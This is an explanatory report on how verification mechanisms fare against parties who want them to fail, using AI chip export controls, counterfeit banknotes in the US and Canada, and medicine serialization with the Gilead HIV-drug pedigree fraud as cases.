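# Which AI verification mechanisms hold when the verified party wants them to fail

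## What does it mean to check someone who wants the check to fail?

Verification means finding out whether someone is keeping to a rule. In AI governance, the rules cover things like where advanced chips may go, how much computation a developer may use to train a model, and which tests a model must pass before release. The verifier, the party that checks, rarely sees the regulated act itself, so it relies on signals. A signal is any evidence the verifier uses to judge compliance, such as a shipping record, a serial number or a log of what a computer did. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, define a verification mechanism as a process or tool that gives one party greater confidence that another is following the agreed rules, typically by detecting violations.

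Many signals pass through the hands of the party they concern. This is often harmless. A parcel's tracking number works well because sender, courier and recipient all want the parcel to arrive. That shared interest is missing when the party handling the signal would gain if it vanished or gave a false answer. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) starts from this case, assuming that one side is actively trying to hide what it does.

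### Why AI rules depend on signals

Most of the facts that matter to AI rules can't be seen on the hardware. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers export controls, and its rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre, wherever it is, that supplies significant computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. They need no such licence if the computing power goes to commercial recommender systems, the software with which shops and social media pick what to show people, so the same chip in the same rack may or may not require a licence depending on its use. Under BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), the licence requirement also depends on where the buyer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters,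 even when the buyer is somewhere else.

Domestic reporting duties depend on the developer in the same way. Scher and Thiergart cite the EU AI Act and a 2023 US executive order (since revoked) as policies based partly on the amount of computation used to train a model, and the developer is the one who knows that amount. The stakes would be higher in international agreements, because a state that holds back while a rival secretly carries on may lose a strategic advantage. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that states may therefore refuse to limit their own AI work unless they can check on each other.

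The November 2026 BIS rule also requires a licence for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, meaning that a product moves from its approved buyer or place to one that is not approved. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note on the rule, describes an exception for buyers with a US headquarters or a US parent, provided the exporter, reexporter or transferor reports to the government. In a hypothetical case that illustrates the roles, a reseller in Malaysia has taken delivery of 600 servers for an American company's data centre and has to report where they are.

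The reseller is the holder. It has the servers and writes the report, so it could falsify either. The chip maker is the issuer, because it gave each chip its serial number. A serial number is a mark, a signal attached to a thing. BIS is the verifier. The chip maker's list of the numbers it shipped can serve as a registry, a list of issued marks or items that someone other than the holder keeps. The reseller's report has no separate issuer, because the reseller wrote it.

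### Four ways for a signal to fail

To strip a mark is to remove it, as a thief does when he files the frame number off a stolen bicycle. To forge is to make a false mark or record that passes as genuine, as a teenager does when he prints an identity card that makes him two years older. To reuse is to attach a genuine mark to something the issuer never meant it for, as a bar does when it refills a famous distillery's bottle with cheap whisky. To omit is to leave a thing or activity out of the record altogether. A café owner who pockets some of the day's cash without writing receipts does this, and he does not need to falsify any.

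The reseller could do all four. It could remove the numbers from servers it plans to resell, invent delivery papers, show genuine numbers on the wrong machines, or leave some of its stock unreported.

The distinction matters because a defence against one of these failures may not stop another. A mark that is hard to copy hinders forgery but not reuse, since a reused mark is real. Someone can detect reuse by checking a registry and finding the same number in two places, or in the wrong one. A verifier can detect stripping only by expecting every item to carry a mark and treating unmarked items as suspect. Omission leaves the verifier nothing to examine, so detecting it requires a second record from somebody with different interests. For example, *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) compares the $3.8 billion of servers that China recorded as imports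 from Malaysia in 2024–25 with the $0.6 billion that Malaysia recorded as exports. Such a gap doesn't prove any particular crime, and customs offices can classify the same goods differently, but neither country's figures alone would have revealed the discrepancy.

### Declared and undeclared activity

Because a developer can leave things out of its reports, verification has two parts that need different evidence. Baker and colleagues separate checking that declared (self-reported) uses of large-scale computing power comply with the rules from checking that there are no undeclared uses. Once a developer has declared a training run, a verifier can check whether the model came from that run and has the properties the rules require. To rule out undeclared activity, the verifier has to check for unexplained chip time in known data centres, and for hidden data centres or large scattered collections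 of chips. Similarly, a tax inspector can check declared income by going through a firm's books, but needs bank records or an informant to find a second business in a cousin's name.

Wasil and colleagues draw a similar line between unauthorised training runs and unauthorised data centres, but the two divisions differ slightly. A forbidden training run can be an undeclared activity at a declared site. Compute accounting addresses this case. The operator logs what its chips did, the verifier tests whether the log is right, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. Scher and Thiergart, who describe this process, call the last step non-trivial.

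To find hidden chips, they propose tracking chips from the point of manufacture. Few companies make advanced chips, so a verifier could count them as they leave the factory, or establish an opening stock through declarations and inspections, and then monitor each one. Checking which known chips have gone missing is much easier than searching for secret buildings. The count must stay accurate as chips are resold, however. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said in an interview for *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, with an opening for smuggling at each sale.

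The larger a project is, the harder it is to leave out of a declaration. Baker and colleagues consider only the use of thousands of chips over several months, partly to spare small-scale work from intrusion. Scher and Thiergart are less comfortable excluding small sites, because distributed training methods might let groups of around 5,000 chips carry out a large run together. If a verifier tightens only its checks on declarations, a determined cheat will stop making false declarations and start leaving things out.

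### Four questions to put to any signal

How a signal will fare against an unwilling holder depends mostly on the answers to four questions, and they apply equally to a banknote's security thread, the number on a medicine pack and the log of a data centre:

- Who carries the signal, or writes it?
- What does the holder gain by losing it or faking it?
- What does the verifier conclude when the signal is missing?
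- Who checks it, and against which record?

In the reseller's case, as is common in export control, the evidence comes from an interested party. Under a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register, a company that wants to sell certain chips to China has to certify, among other things, that its customer will screen out unauthorised remote users. This certificate is weak evidence of what happens in the customer's data centre, because it is one interested party's written word about what another will do later. It is still useful because prosecutors can bring charges over a false one.

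### What the holder gains, and how often a cheat must fail

The holder's gain determines how good a check has to be. Let G be what the holder gains if it cheats and nobody notices, L what it loses if the verifier catches it, and p the chance that the verifier does. The average result of cheating is then

(1 − p) × G − p × L

which is above zero only while

p < G / (G + L).

With G = 10 and L = 90, the threshold is 10/100, or 10%. If the verifier catches one cheat in nine, cheating loses on average, even though eight in nine succeed. With G = 90 and L = 10, the threshold rises to 90%.

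The formula also shows why an imperfect check can be worth having. Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, argues that a mechanism that determined smugglers can evade is still valuable if it makes evasion more costly. Suppose evasion costs the cheat 5 units whether or not it works. The threshold becomes (G − 5)/(G + L), which is 5% in the first example, so the verifier needs to catch only half as many cheats.

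The formula makes three assumptions that are doubtful when the party being checked is a state or a large AI developer. One is that a cheat who is caught loses the gain. If the verifier finds out only after a forbidden model exists, the cheat may keep it, and cheating is then worthwhile whenever the probability of detection, p, is below G/L, the gain divided by the penalty. If G exceeds L, even certain detection does not deter. This supports Wasil and colleagues' case for warnings that are reliable and also arrive before a violator has any meaningful advantage.

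The formula also assumes that detection leads to a penalty. Avellar stresses that the mechanisms detect violations but do not enforce anything on their own. If the authorities punish only half of the cheaters they detect, and the rest keep their gains, a 20% detection rate deters only as much as a 10% rate would.

The last difficulty is that nobody knows p. Prosecutors and journalists have exposed more than ten schemes for smuggling AI chips, but those are only the ones that somebody detected. Feldgoise said it makes a big difference whether 50% or 90% of the trade is hidden. Smugglers are deterred by their own estimate of p, which may be no better than the government's.

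### What a missing mark means

Nobody suspects a café customer who has no receipt, but border officials turn away a traveller who has no passport. The document matters less than what an official concludes when it is missing, and whoever writes the rule chooses that conclusion.

The Chip Security Act, a US bill that had not become law by early December 2026, has had two different triggers for reporting. The text introduced in 2025 would have required licence holders to report when they obtained credible information that a chip was somewhere other than its approved location. A holder that learned nothing would have had nothing to report and would have appeared to comply. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, which requires a report whenever a chip's security mechanism still fails to confirm, after reasonable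 time for repairs, that nobody has diverted the chip. This stricter rule has a precedent in nuclear non-proliferation, where, as Baker and colleagues note, inspectors may presume that a party that refuses to cooperate has committed a violation.

A rule that treats a missing mark as guilt works only if honest holders seldom lose the mark by accident. Suppose that smugglers divert 10 chips out of 10,000 and those chips stop answering, while 100 others fail to answer because of faulty networks and flat batteries. About one in eleven of the 110 silent chips has been diverted. If faults silence only 5 honest chips, two in three of the silent chips have been diverted.

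Honest holders may also have reasons to resist a check. Baker and colleagues warn that verification can expose models, data and code to theft and can concentrate information and power, so a company that refuses inspectors access to its systems may be protecting trade secrets. If the verifier can check without seeing those secrets, a dishonest company can't use them as an excuse to refuse.

### Who checks, and who picks the sample

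Avellar lists three parties that could check exports: BIS, the exporting company, or an independent auditor accredited by BIS. No accreditation scheme exists yet. BIS is short of money and works with outdated technology, and Avellar concludes that the workable methods are those that rely on private companies. But an exporter that checks its own customers has an interest in the result, since it earns money on the sale, although it also fears the penalty.

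No verifier can look at everything, but random sampling makes up for a great deal. If a share f of the items is in violation and the inspector picks one at random, the chance that it is clean is 1 − f. The chance that n random picks are all clean is (1 − f)^n. So the inspector finds at least one violation with probability

1 − (1 − f)^n.

Suppose the Malaysian reseller has diverted 30 of its 600 servers, so f = 5%. An inspector who checks 60 serial numbers at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one server missing. (The exact figure for a stock of 600 is 96%, because the inspector never picks the same server twice.) The size of the stock hardly matters, and 60 random picks would do about as well against 60,000 servers with 3,000 missing. Detection is much harder when f is small. If only 1% of the servers are missing, 60 picks find a gap 45% of the time, and the inspector needs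 about 300 picks for a 95% chance.

A few random checks can be enough to deter violations. If G = 10 and L = 90, deterrence requires a 10% chance of catching a violation, and at a 5% violation rate, three random picks give a 14% chance.

All of this depends on the sample being random. If the reseller chooses which 60 servers to show, it will choose from the 570 it still has. None of those are violations, so the chance of detection, 1 − (1 − 0)^n, is zero for any sample size n up to 570. Asking for 100 or 500 servers would show only that the reseller has that many. A sample of 60 that would have caught the cheat 95% of the time if drawn at random now never does, and the paperwork from the two inspections looks identical.

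Control over timing has much the same effect as control over the sample. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that the Chip Security Act's list of acceptable mechanisms includes "periodic" on-site audits without requiring random ones. A holder with advance notice can remove incriminating items before the auditors arrive, or bring missing ones back. For this reason, nuclear inspectors make unannounced visits as well as scheduled ones. Remote video has a related weakness. Avellar considers it easier to stage than a physical visit, and the holder usually has the camera.

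A random sample can't reveal items missing from the list it is drawn from. If the inspector samples from the reseller's own inventory, and the 30 diverted servers never appeared in it, then f on the list is again zero, and the inspector could check every line without finding a false one. To catch the omission, the inspector has to draw from a registry that the reseller did not write, such as the chip maker's list of what it shipped, and ask to see those machines. By Rehman's reading, the Chip Security Act allows, but does not require, the Commerce Department to maintain its own list of where each exported advanced chip is and who uses it.

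## Why do so few forged banknotes circulate, and when has that failed?

A shopkeeper has no registry to check a banknote against, so she must rely on marks that the customer may have printed himself. Even so, forged notes are rare in the United States, the euro area and Canada, in large part because whoever accepts a fake bears the loss. The person best placed to check a note therefore gains from checking it. This protection failed for a period in Canada, and the country's central bank and police recorded the failure in detail.

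### Marks for three kinds of checker

Central banks put many security features on each note because different checkers use different ones. The public relies on touch and sight. The National Research Council's *A Path to the Next Generation of U.S. Banknotes* (2007) lists the feel of the paper, the watermark, the security strip and ink that changes colour with the viewing angle. People in the euro area learn to "feel, look and tilt" a note, according to the European Central Bank's *Number of counterfeit euro banknotes remains low in 2025* (2026). The Council's committee wanted public features to be familiar, visible on a worn note in poor light, and usable without any tool. It also wanted the checks to be quick and conclusive, because cashiers dislike refusing a customer's money.

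Vending machines and cash counters form a second layer of checks by reading properties that people can't see, such as magnetic ink and fluorescence. Manufacturers told the committee that even simple machines caught 90% of American-made fakes and that better ones caught nearly all, although these figures came from controlled tests. A machine that rejects a note usually returns it to the customer, so the fake stays in circulation and nobody counts it.

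The central bank checks notes last. Commercial banks send it their worn and surplus notes, and the Bank of Canada inspects every note that reaches its operations centres on high-speed equipment. The US Federal Reserve can recognise even "supernotes", very good forgeries of US notes that the American government attributes to North Korea. This check comes too late to help whoever accepted the fake, but it takes the fake out of circulation and shows how many fakes get that far. The layers of checking can't be strictly ranked, however. An experienced cash handler, not a machine, first caught a supernote, because it felt wrong.

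### Five classes of counterfeiter

The committee sorted counterfeiters by their tools and methods:

| Class | Typical practice |
|---|---|
| Primitive | Alters notes by hand, in very small numbers |
| Opportunist | Usually a young adult with home office equipment who makes a few notes at a time |
| Petty criminal | Uses similar equipment plus specialist materials, and means to keep going |
| Professional criminal | Has printing skills, often belongs to a group, and produces in bulk |
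| State-sponsored | Has the resources of a government printer |

The committee used the classification to judge which counterfeiters each mark on US notes deterred. It concluded that the existing marks were no significant obstacle to professionals or states. However, these groups print and store large quantities of notes, which police can find and seize. An opportunist has no stockpile, so the marks on the note and the person at the till have to stop him.

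Figures for the 2005 fiscal year from the Secret Service, which investigates counterfeiting in the US, show how much it matters who checks the notes. Inside the country, fakes from ink-jet printers made up $29 million of the $56 million that counterfeiters spent, and state-sponsored notes made up $1.4 million. Abroad, state-sponsored notes made up $3.9 million of $4.8 million. The committee's earlier report, the National Research Council's *Is That Real?* (2006), explains that cash handlers abroad generally examine dollars more carefully, so foreign counterfeiters have to invest in better work. The foreign total is unreliable, but the contrast is large.

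The committee also built a small model of how fakes move from the printer through the shops and out of circulation, to compare two hypothetical security features. Feature A is easy to imitate and easy to check. It deters 10% of attempts to make fakes and 90% of attempts to spend them. Feature B is hard to imitate and hard to check. It deters 90% of attempts to make fakes and 10% of attempts to spend them. With either feature, 9% of attempted fakes get through the first transaction (0.9 × 0.1). But a fake that gets past one cashier must then get past the next, where it fails nine times in ten with A and one time in ten with B. In the committee's calculation, B leaves three times as much counterfeit money in circulation as A.

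The committee invented these percentages and never tested the model against data, so the factor of three means little. The ranking is more believable, because most notes change hands many times.

### Counting fakes that nobody has found

Nobody can count the fakes in circulation directly, so the Federal Reserve study *Estimating the Volume of Counterfeit U.S. Currency in Circulation* (Judson, 2025) estimates their number in two ways.

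In the 2023 fiscal year, the Federal Reserve's sorting machines found 7.6 suspected fakes per million $100 notes. Multiplying that rate by the value of the $100 notes inside the US gives between $2.8 million and $8.5 million in forged hundreds, depending on how many genuine ones are abroad. This is a lower bound, because commercial banks remove many of the fakes before they send their notes to the Federal Reserve.

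The other side is the Secret Service's count of fakes that somebody accepted. In the same year these came to $102 million. That is a yearly flow, and turning it into the amount in circulation at any one moment requires the average lifespan of a fake:

amount in circulation = yearly flow × average lifespan in years.

If a fake lasts a month, about $8.5 million in fakes is in circulation ($102 million × 1/12). If it lasts three months, the total is about $25 million. Secret Service investigators believe that a fake rarely survives more than a couple of transactions. Judson concludes that about $15 million is in circulation, or 1 fake in 80,000 notes, and at most $30 million, or 1 in 40,000.

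The US Treasury estimated from 2005 data that 1 in 10,000 notes was counterfeit. Judson attributes the drop in the estimate partly to more secure notes and better public education, but also to greater confidence that fakes don't last long, so part of the drop reflects a revised method rather than fewer fakes.

The lifespan is the weakest part of the estimate because it rests on investigators' experience. In 2007 the National Research Council quoted a Secret Service estimate that the counterfeit money in circulation was up to five times what the agency recovered in a year. For 2023 that would be around $500 million, more than thirty times Judson's figure. Her figure is more plausible because long-lived fakes would keep turning up in bank deposits, and unless commercial banks caught almost all of them, the Federal Reserve's machines would find far more than they do. Neither method includes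 fakes that people throw away without reporting them.

Nearly 90% of fake US notes of $20 and below are of low quality, with little or no attempt to copy the security features. Someone with minimal training could spot them with the naked eye, and they pass only when the recipient barely looks. Better fakes of these denominations cost the American public less than $2 million in 2023. The ECB likewise reports that most fake euro notes have no security features or very poor imitations of them.

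Judson's 1 in 80,000, or 12.5 per million, measures something different from the ECB's 14 per million for 2025. The ECB divides all the fakes withdrawn during the year, about 444,000, by the number of genuine notes in circulation. Judson estimates how many fakes are in circulation at one moment. If half of all dollars are abroad, the American figure calculated the ECB's way would be around 90 per million by value.

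### What happened in Canada

Canada also counts fakes found in a year per million genuine notes. The rate was well below 100 for most of the 1990s (Fung and Shao, 2011, *Counterfeit Quality and Verification in a Monetary Exchange*). Then home computers and printers improved, and the notes' security features did not keep up.

One operation in Windsor, Ontario, put about 70,000 forged $100 notes into circulation at the start of the 2000s. At its height there were about four fakes for every 10,000 genuine hundreds, according to *Regarding the prevalence and impact of counterfeiting in Canada* (2025), a statement the Bank of Canada prepared for use in court. Once the press began to report the case, about 15% of retailers between Windsor and Montréal put up signs refusing $50 or $100 notes. Shops that couldn't quickly spot the few fakes found it safer to refuse all hundreds.

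In 2001 the Bank of Canada issued new $5 and $10 notes with very few security features, and counterfeiters soon began copying them. The national counterfeiting rate peaked in 2004 at 470 per million notes, according to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police's *Counterfeit Currency in Canada* (2007).

The Bank responded in 2004 by issuing notes with a holographic stripe, a security thread and a number that looks complete only when the note is held up to the light. It trained retailers to check these features, withdrew worn notes and vulnerable older series, and pressed police and prosecutors to take the crime seriously. The RCMP set up dedicated teams in Montréal, Toronto and Vancouver. By July 2007 the counterfeiting rate was 133 per million, and Fung and Shao found that it had returned to its pre-2000 level by the time they wrote.

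Since all this happened at once, the figures can't show how much each measure contributed. The RCMP says that criminals' move into credit and debit card fraud may also have contributed. Some evidence suggests the new marks helped, because amateurs avoided the striped notes and kept copying older series with fewer features, while only well-financed groups attempted the new ones. But the older notes were still valid, so counterfeiters could choose which generation of marks to forge, and shops had to accept even the notes with the weakest marks.

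Professional counterfeiters had caught up by 2008, when they passed more than 63,700 forged $100 notes of the striped design, mainly in Toronto and Montréal, where 7% and 8% of retailers put up refusal signs. In April of that year, the Bank of Canada warned in *Counterfeit $100 notes discovered* that counterfeiters look for places where they can tell that people aren't checking. It described the fakes then appearing in Toronto as easy to detect beside a genuine note.

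From 2011 the Bank replaced its paper notes with polymer (plastic) ones, which were rarely forged at first. Central Banking's *Counterfeiting rate ‘extremely low’ for Canadian polymer notes* gives a rate of 0.56 per million when polymer already made up 75% of notes in circulation. But the number of forged $100 notes in circulation rose from 3,984 in 2015 to 13,685 in 2018, according to the RCMP's *Statistics pertaining to counterfeit Canadian currency*.

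This time, forgers increasingly copied the current notes rather than old ones. Bank of Canada counts by series show that the current polymer design accounted for 35% of the forged $100 notes found in 2016 and 85% (11,608 of 13,682) in 2018. For the $20 note, the polymer share rose from 21% in 2016 to 87% in 2019. By then, withdrawing every paper note would have removed only a small part of the forgeries.

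Shops again began to refuse $100 notes. Douglas Wheeler, who owns several bakeries in Toronto, told CTV News that he stopped taking them after receiving three fakes in a week. He could spot the fakes when he counted the cash, but his staff could not spot the same notes in poorer light with a queue in front of them.

The number of fakes then fell to a low of 15,332 across all denominations in 2022. For 2024 the RCMP and the Bank both give 22,478, and the Bank of Canada's *Currency*, part of its annual report, puts the rate at 9 per million, against a target of no more than 30. In 2025 the count almost doubled to 42,204, and police seized another 154,622 before anyone could spend them, more than three times as many as they seized in 2024. The 18,933 forged hundreds in circulation were the most in any year since at least 2014. Unless the number of genuine notes changed much, the overall rate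 was around 17 per million, which is still low compared with 2004 but rising.

A rate per million can also make an issuer's record look better than it is. Between 2014 and 2024 the number of fakes fell by 64%, but the rate fell by 75%, from 36 to 9 per million, because the number of genuine notes grew substantially. Some of those notes stay in drawers and are never spent. Currency News' *PPM Gives False Sense of Security About Counterfeiting* proposes counting fakes against the notes people use in transactions.

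The Bank of Canada will start to issue a new $20 note in early 2027. Its governor, Tiff Macklem, called the note's security features "easy to check and hard to fake" in a speech, published by the Bank, when he unveiled it in September 2026. The Bank has also begun work on the security features of new $50 and $100 notes, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. Such replacements are expensive. The Bank spent close to $20 million developing the polymer series, and banks, shops and the vending and gaming industries spent an estimated $100 million adapting their machines to it.

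### The economics of checking

*The Economics of Counterfeiting* (Quercioli and Smith, 2015) explains such patterns with a model in which counterfeiters and the people who receive notes both choose how much effort to make. The chance of detection depends on those choices, whereas the deterrence threshold in the previous section treated it as given.

Take a note with face value D. A counterfeiter prints n copies at quality q, which costs c(q), and expects punishment that costs F on average. A recipient catches a fake with probability v. Leaving out police seizures, the counterfeiter's profit is

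(1 − v) × n × D − c(q) − F.

Better quality lowers v but costs more, so the counterfeiter raises q until further improvement would cost more than it earns. Anyone can enter the trade, and more people would join if it made a profit, so in equilibrium the profit is zero. These two conditions determine q and v.

A numerical version, built on the paper's own worked example, shows the result. Let n = 2, F = 10 and c(q) = q², and suppose that catching a fake with probability v takes effort q × v². Solving the two conditions gives:

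| Face value | Quality of fakes | Recipient's effort | Chance of catching a fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 40% |
| 20 | 2.4 | 0.9 | 60% |
| 50 | 4.2 | 2.2 | 72% |
| 100 | 6.2 | 3.6 | 76% |

Counterfeiters make better copies of more valuable notes, but recipients increase their checking effort by more, so the chance of detection rises. Nobody forges notes with a face value of 5 or less, because even two undetected notes would bring in no more than the expected punishment of 10.

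The recipient's side determines how many fakes there are. A recipient loses D only if someone hands her a fake, she misses it, and the next person or bank catches it. If k is the share of notes that are fake and d is the chance that the next checker notices, she chooses her effort e to minimise

e + k × (1 − v) × d × D.

If no notes were forged, checking them would be a waste of time and people would stop. Counterfeiting would then pay, and fakes would return until checking was worthwhile again. So in the model fakes become rare but never disappear, because people keep checking only if some fakes circulate. This may partly explain what happened to Canada's polymer notes, which had been so hard to forge that cashiers had little reason to examine them, although no published data on cashiers' habits confirm it.

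The same expression shows why central banks don't compensate people who end up with a fake. According to the Bank of Canada, no central bank does, because all have concluded that repayment would encourage counterfeiting. A counterfeiter could exchange his own fakes for real money, and honest recipients would check less carefully. If the central bank repaid the full value, the second term would vanish, and the recipient's best effort would be zero. If it repaid half, her loss would be D/2, and k would have to double for her to check as carefully as before.

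Refusing compensation has a drawback, however. A shopkeeper wants to know whether a note is genuine before she accepts it, but once she has accepted a fake, she can recover her money only if the next person doesn't look. Quercioli and Smith assume that nobody knowingly passes on a fake, which is a crime in the US, but under their formula people would have a reason to do it. If she hands the note to the police instead, she loses its value and may spend an afternoon answering questions. The National Research Council's committee suspected that many people would rather destroy the note or keep it as a souvenir, which deprives investigators of evidence. It suggested a reward that the government would pay only once a court had convicted the counterfeiter. Counterfeiters would gain nothing by handing in their own notes, and recipients would still have a reason to check, since a conviction might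 never come.

Quercioli and Smith tested their predictions mainly on Secret Service records, including 8.5 million fakes that entered circulation between 1995 and 2004 and 5.6 million that police seized before they circulated. Cheap digital printing accounted for an average of 81% of the forged $5 notes that people accepted and 43% of the forged hundreds, as one would expect if recipients look harder at hundreds. Fakes were rarest among $1 notes, at about 2 per million a year, against 72 among $20 notes. The model also predicts that fakes become rare again at very high values. American notes don't show this because they stop at $100, but the rate for the €500 note was less than a tenth of that for the €200 note.

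The most telling evidence comes from the Federal Reserve's own catches. Low-value fakes are the crudest, so one would expect shops and banks to remove them early. In fact the Federal Reserve found a larger share of the forged $1 notes than of the forged fives, and the share went on falling up to the $50 note. Crude forgeries of small notes survived all the way to the last checker because nobody before it had bothered to look. (The share rises again at $100, which the economists attribute to fakes good enough to get past commercial banks.)

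Canada provided another test in the 1970s, when it introduced multicoloured notes one denomination at a time. The rate of fakes fell by between 93% and 99% for each denomination, but only temporarily. Colour was hard to print and anyone could see it at a glance, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from the notes being harder to forge and how much from their being easier to check.

Other economists disagree about whether easier checking reduces counterfeiting. In Quercioli and Smith's model it does. In Fung and Shao's, harder checking reduces counterfeiting, because sellers who find it harder to check will trade only when a larger share of buyers have genuine money. Fung and Shao call this result seemingly counterintuitive. Canada's recovery after 2004, when the Bank was training shops to check notes, fits Quercioli and Smith's model better, though the new notes and the police teams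 arrived in the same years.

Models differ on whether a country can settle at a moderate level of counterfeiting. In a 1997 model by the economist Yvan Lengwiler, which Judson summarises, only two outcomes are stable, no counterfeiting or a high level of it. Which one a country gets depends on the note's face value and how difficult it is to copy, and the central bank can make copying harder by paying for a better note. Quercioli and Smith's model has a single equilibrium for each denomination, usually with a few fakes. Canada at its worst had about 1 fake per 2,100 notes, enough to alarm shopkeepers, though nearly all notes were genuine, and the rate fell after the Bank issued better ones. That looks more like a rate that shifts with costs and attention than a jump between two fixed states. Lengwiler's model still gives an issuer a reason to act early, since it implies that a high level,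 once established, would not fall by itself.

### The four questions, for banknotes

A banknote carries its own security marks. The central bank that issues it wants those marks to work, and the person paying with it provides no information that the verifier must take on trust.

A holder gains nothing by removing a banknote's marks, because that leaves only paper or plastic. Withholding a note gains nothing either, since it buys nothing until someone presents it. That leaves mostly forgery, which earns a successful forger the face value less his costs. Central banks can therefore concentrate on making forgery expensive.

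Recipients refuse a note when a mark is missing. This strict rule seldom hurts honest people, because central banks withdraw worn notes whose marks have become hard to read. Honest people did suffer in Canada in 2001, when shops stopped trusting the marks and refused genuine $100 notes along with forged ones.

The weak point is the person checking the note. Recipients are supposed to check notes because they bear the loss from a fake, but in a bakery the cashier does the checking and the owner bears the loss. Judson notes that some American retailers can detect fakes but tell staff not to challenge anyone, because a violent confrontation would cost more than the note. Security marks don't protect a shop if the cashier doesn't look at them or isn't allowed to act on them.

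A cashier checks a note against her memory of a genuine one, or against another note from the till. That works for colour and texture but not for serial numbers. The North Vancouver RCMP's *Police warn of increase counterfeit bills circulating in community* (March 2026) described high-quality forged $50 and $100 notes that businesses had accepted over the previous two months. Every one the police seized had the same serial number. A cashier holding one of these notes can't see that the others share its number, and she has no registry in which to look it up.

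## When have serial numbers on medicines stopped fakes, and when have they been defeated?

The United States and the European Union both require drug makers to give each pack of most prescription medicines its own serial number and record it in a database, a practice called serialization. A pharmacist can then look up the number. American law relies mainly on records that pass from seller to buyer, and one group of wholesalers falsified such records to get black-market HIV drugs into thousands of pharmacies. European law relies on a shared registry that should accept each number only once.

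### Two ways to use a number

The US Drug Supply Chain Security Act of 2013 applies to manufacturers, repackagers, wholesalers and dispensers (mostly pharmacies). The maker puts a barcode on every package with a product code, a serial number, a lot number and an expiry date, according to Freyr Solutions' *DSCSA final compliance deadline for small dispensers*. At each sale, the seller sends the buyer an electronic record of the sale and a statement vouching for it, so in principle an investigator can trace any package back to its maker.

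Trading partners check the serial number only in certain cases. *FDA Provides a Little Breathing Room for Small Dispensers*, a guide from the wholesaler Morris & Dickson, lists verifying suspect packages and answering other partners' verification requests among a pharmacy's duties. A pharmacy doesn't have to check every number before dispensing, and nobody cancels the number afterwards.

The EU's Falsified Medicines Directive dates from 2011, and its detailed rules have applied since February 2019. Under these rules, described in the European Commission's *Trends in the falsification of medicinal products* (2024), the maker prints a unique barcode on each pack, closes the pack with a device that should reveal tampering, and uploads the number to a central hub that connects national databases. Wholesalers must scan riskier packs but can skip those that come from the maker or its designated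 wholesaler. The pharmacy scans every pack when dispensing it and, if the number is valid, retires ("decommissions") the number. Every later check of that number fails. A second attempt to retire it sets off an alarm, according to *securPharm* (2026) by ABDA, the German pharmacists' federation.

Suppose a patient collects a bottle in March and sells it unopened to a dealer, who puts it back on the market in May, where a second pharmacy buys it. In the US, if the second pharmacy asks the maker whether the number is genuine, the maker says yes. The pharmacy can discover the resale only by tracing the sales records back and finding that another pharmacy had already bought the bottle. In the EU, the first pharmacy retired the number in March, so the second pharmacy's scan fails.

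The European registry, however, records when a number starts and stops being valid but not where the pack is in between. National authorities can't readily trace a suspicious pack across borders either, although the rules entitle them to a full audit trail. If a wholesaler diverts an unsold pack to an unapproved buyer, the registry still lists its number as valid. If the American records are complete and have not been falsified, they would show who had the pack last.

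### The HIV drugs that came back

Gilead Sciences makes several of the main HIV drugs, including Biktarvy and Descovy. It sells them to authorised wholesalers, which may sell surplus stock to other licensed wholesalers. Each bottle comes with a "pedigree" that lists every sale back to the maker, and pharmacies rely on it to confirm that the bottle is authentic. *Memorandum Decision and Order* (Donnelly, 2023), by the federal judge in Gilead's civil lawsuit, describes this trade and the fraud that Gilead alleges.

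Gilead (2022) announced in January that distributors had sold US pharmacies 85,247 bottles of Gilead-branded medicine with forged supply-chain documents over two years. The company valued the bottles at more than $250 million, or about $2,900 each, according to CTV News' *Gilead says counterfeit versions of its HIV drugs ended up with patients*. Gilead said many came from suppliers who had bought them from patients, often poor people who were homeless or addicted to drugs. Everything it seized, at 17 locations in eight states, had false papers, and many items also had fake leaflets or caps.

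Gilead calls all 85,247 of these bottles counterfeit. BioSpace's *Gilead Alleges $250 Million of Counterfeit HIV Drugs Were Sold* notes that the company uses the word for genuine drugs with false papers as well as fake pills. Gilead had received only a limited number of reports of bottles with the wrong medicine inside, so the total doesn't show how many patients took the wrong drug.

The lawsuit describes a chain of specialists. Collectors bought bottles on the street, removed the patients' labels and invented pedigrees. Shell companies sold the bottles to established, licensed distributors, which supplied the pharmacies. When a shell company attracted attention, it closed and a new one replaced it. Gilead alleges that one distributor, Scripts Wholesale, sold more than 54,000 bottles between 2017 and 2021, all with false pedigrees. It puts the company's revenue from them at over $137 million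 and its profit at $7.2 million, or roughly $130 in profit per bottle.

### What the courts have established

In a preliminary decision in July 2023, Donnelly kept a Scripts savings account of almost $5.5 million frozen because she found that Gilead was likely to win, though she noted that a trial could reconsider the facts. Scripts had argued that the pedigrees couldn't be counterfeit because they came with genuine Gilead medicine. She rejected this because an invented history hides that a bottle came from a street buyback, and the maker needs the real history to recall faulty products.

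Safe Chain Solutions, a Maryland distributor, settled without a finding at trial. Under the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York's *Consent Judgment and Permanent Injunction* (2024), the company and its owners gave up $2.73 million and accepted a ban on trading in Gilead products, including authentic ones.

The settlement combines a weak check with a heavy penalty. Gilead may send an independent firm to audit Safe Chain's records only once a year, with thirty days' notice. But if a court finds a breach, Gilead can claim 100 times the wholesale price of whatever Safe Chain sold. Even if the goods cost Safe Chain nothing, it would gain only about their wholesale price. By the deterrence formula in the first section, cheating therefore pays only if the chance of getting caught is below 1/(1 + 100), or about 1%.

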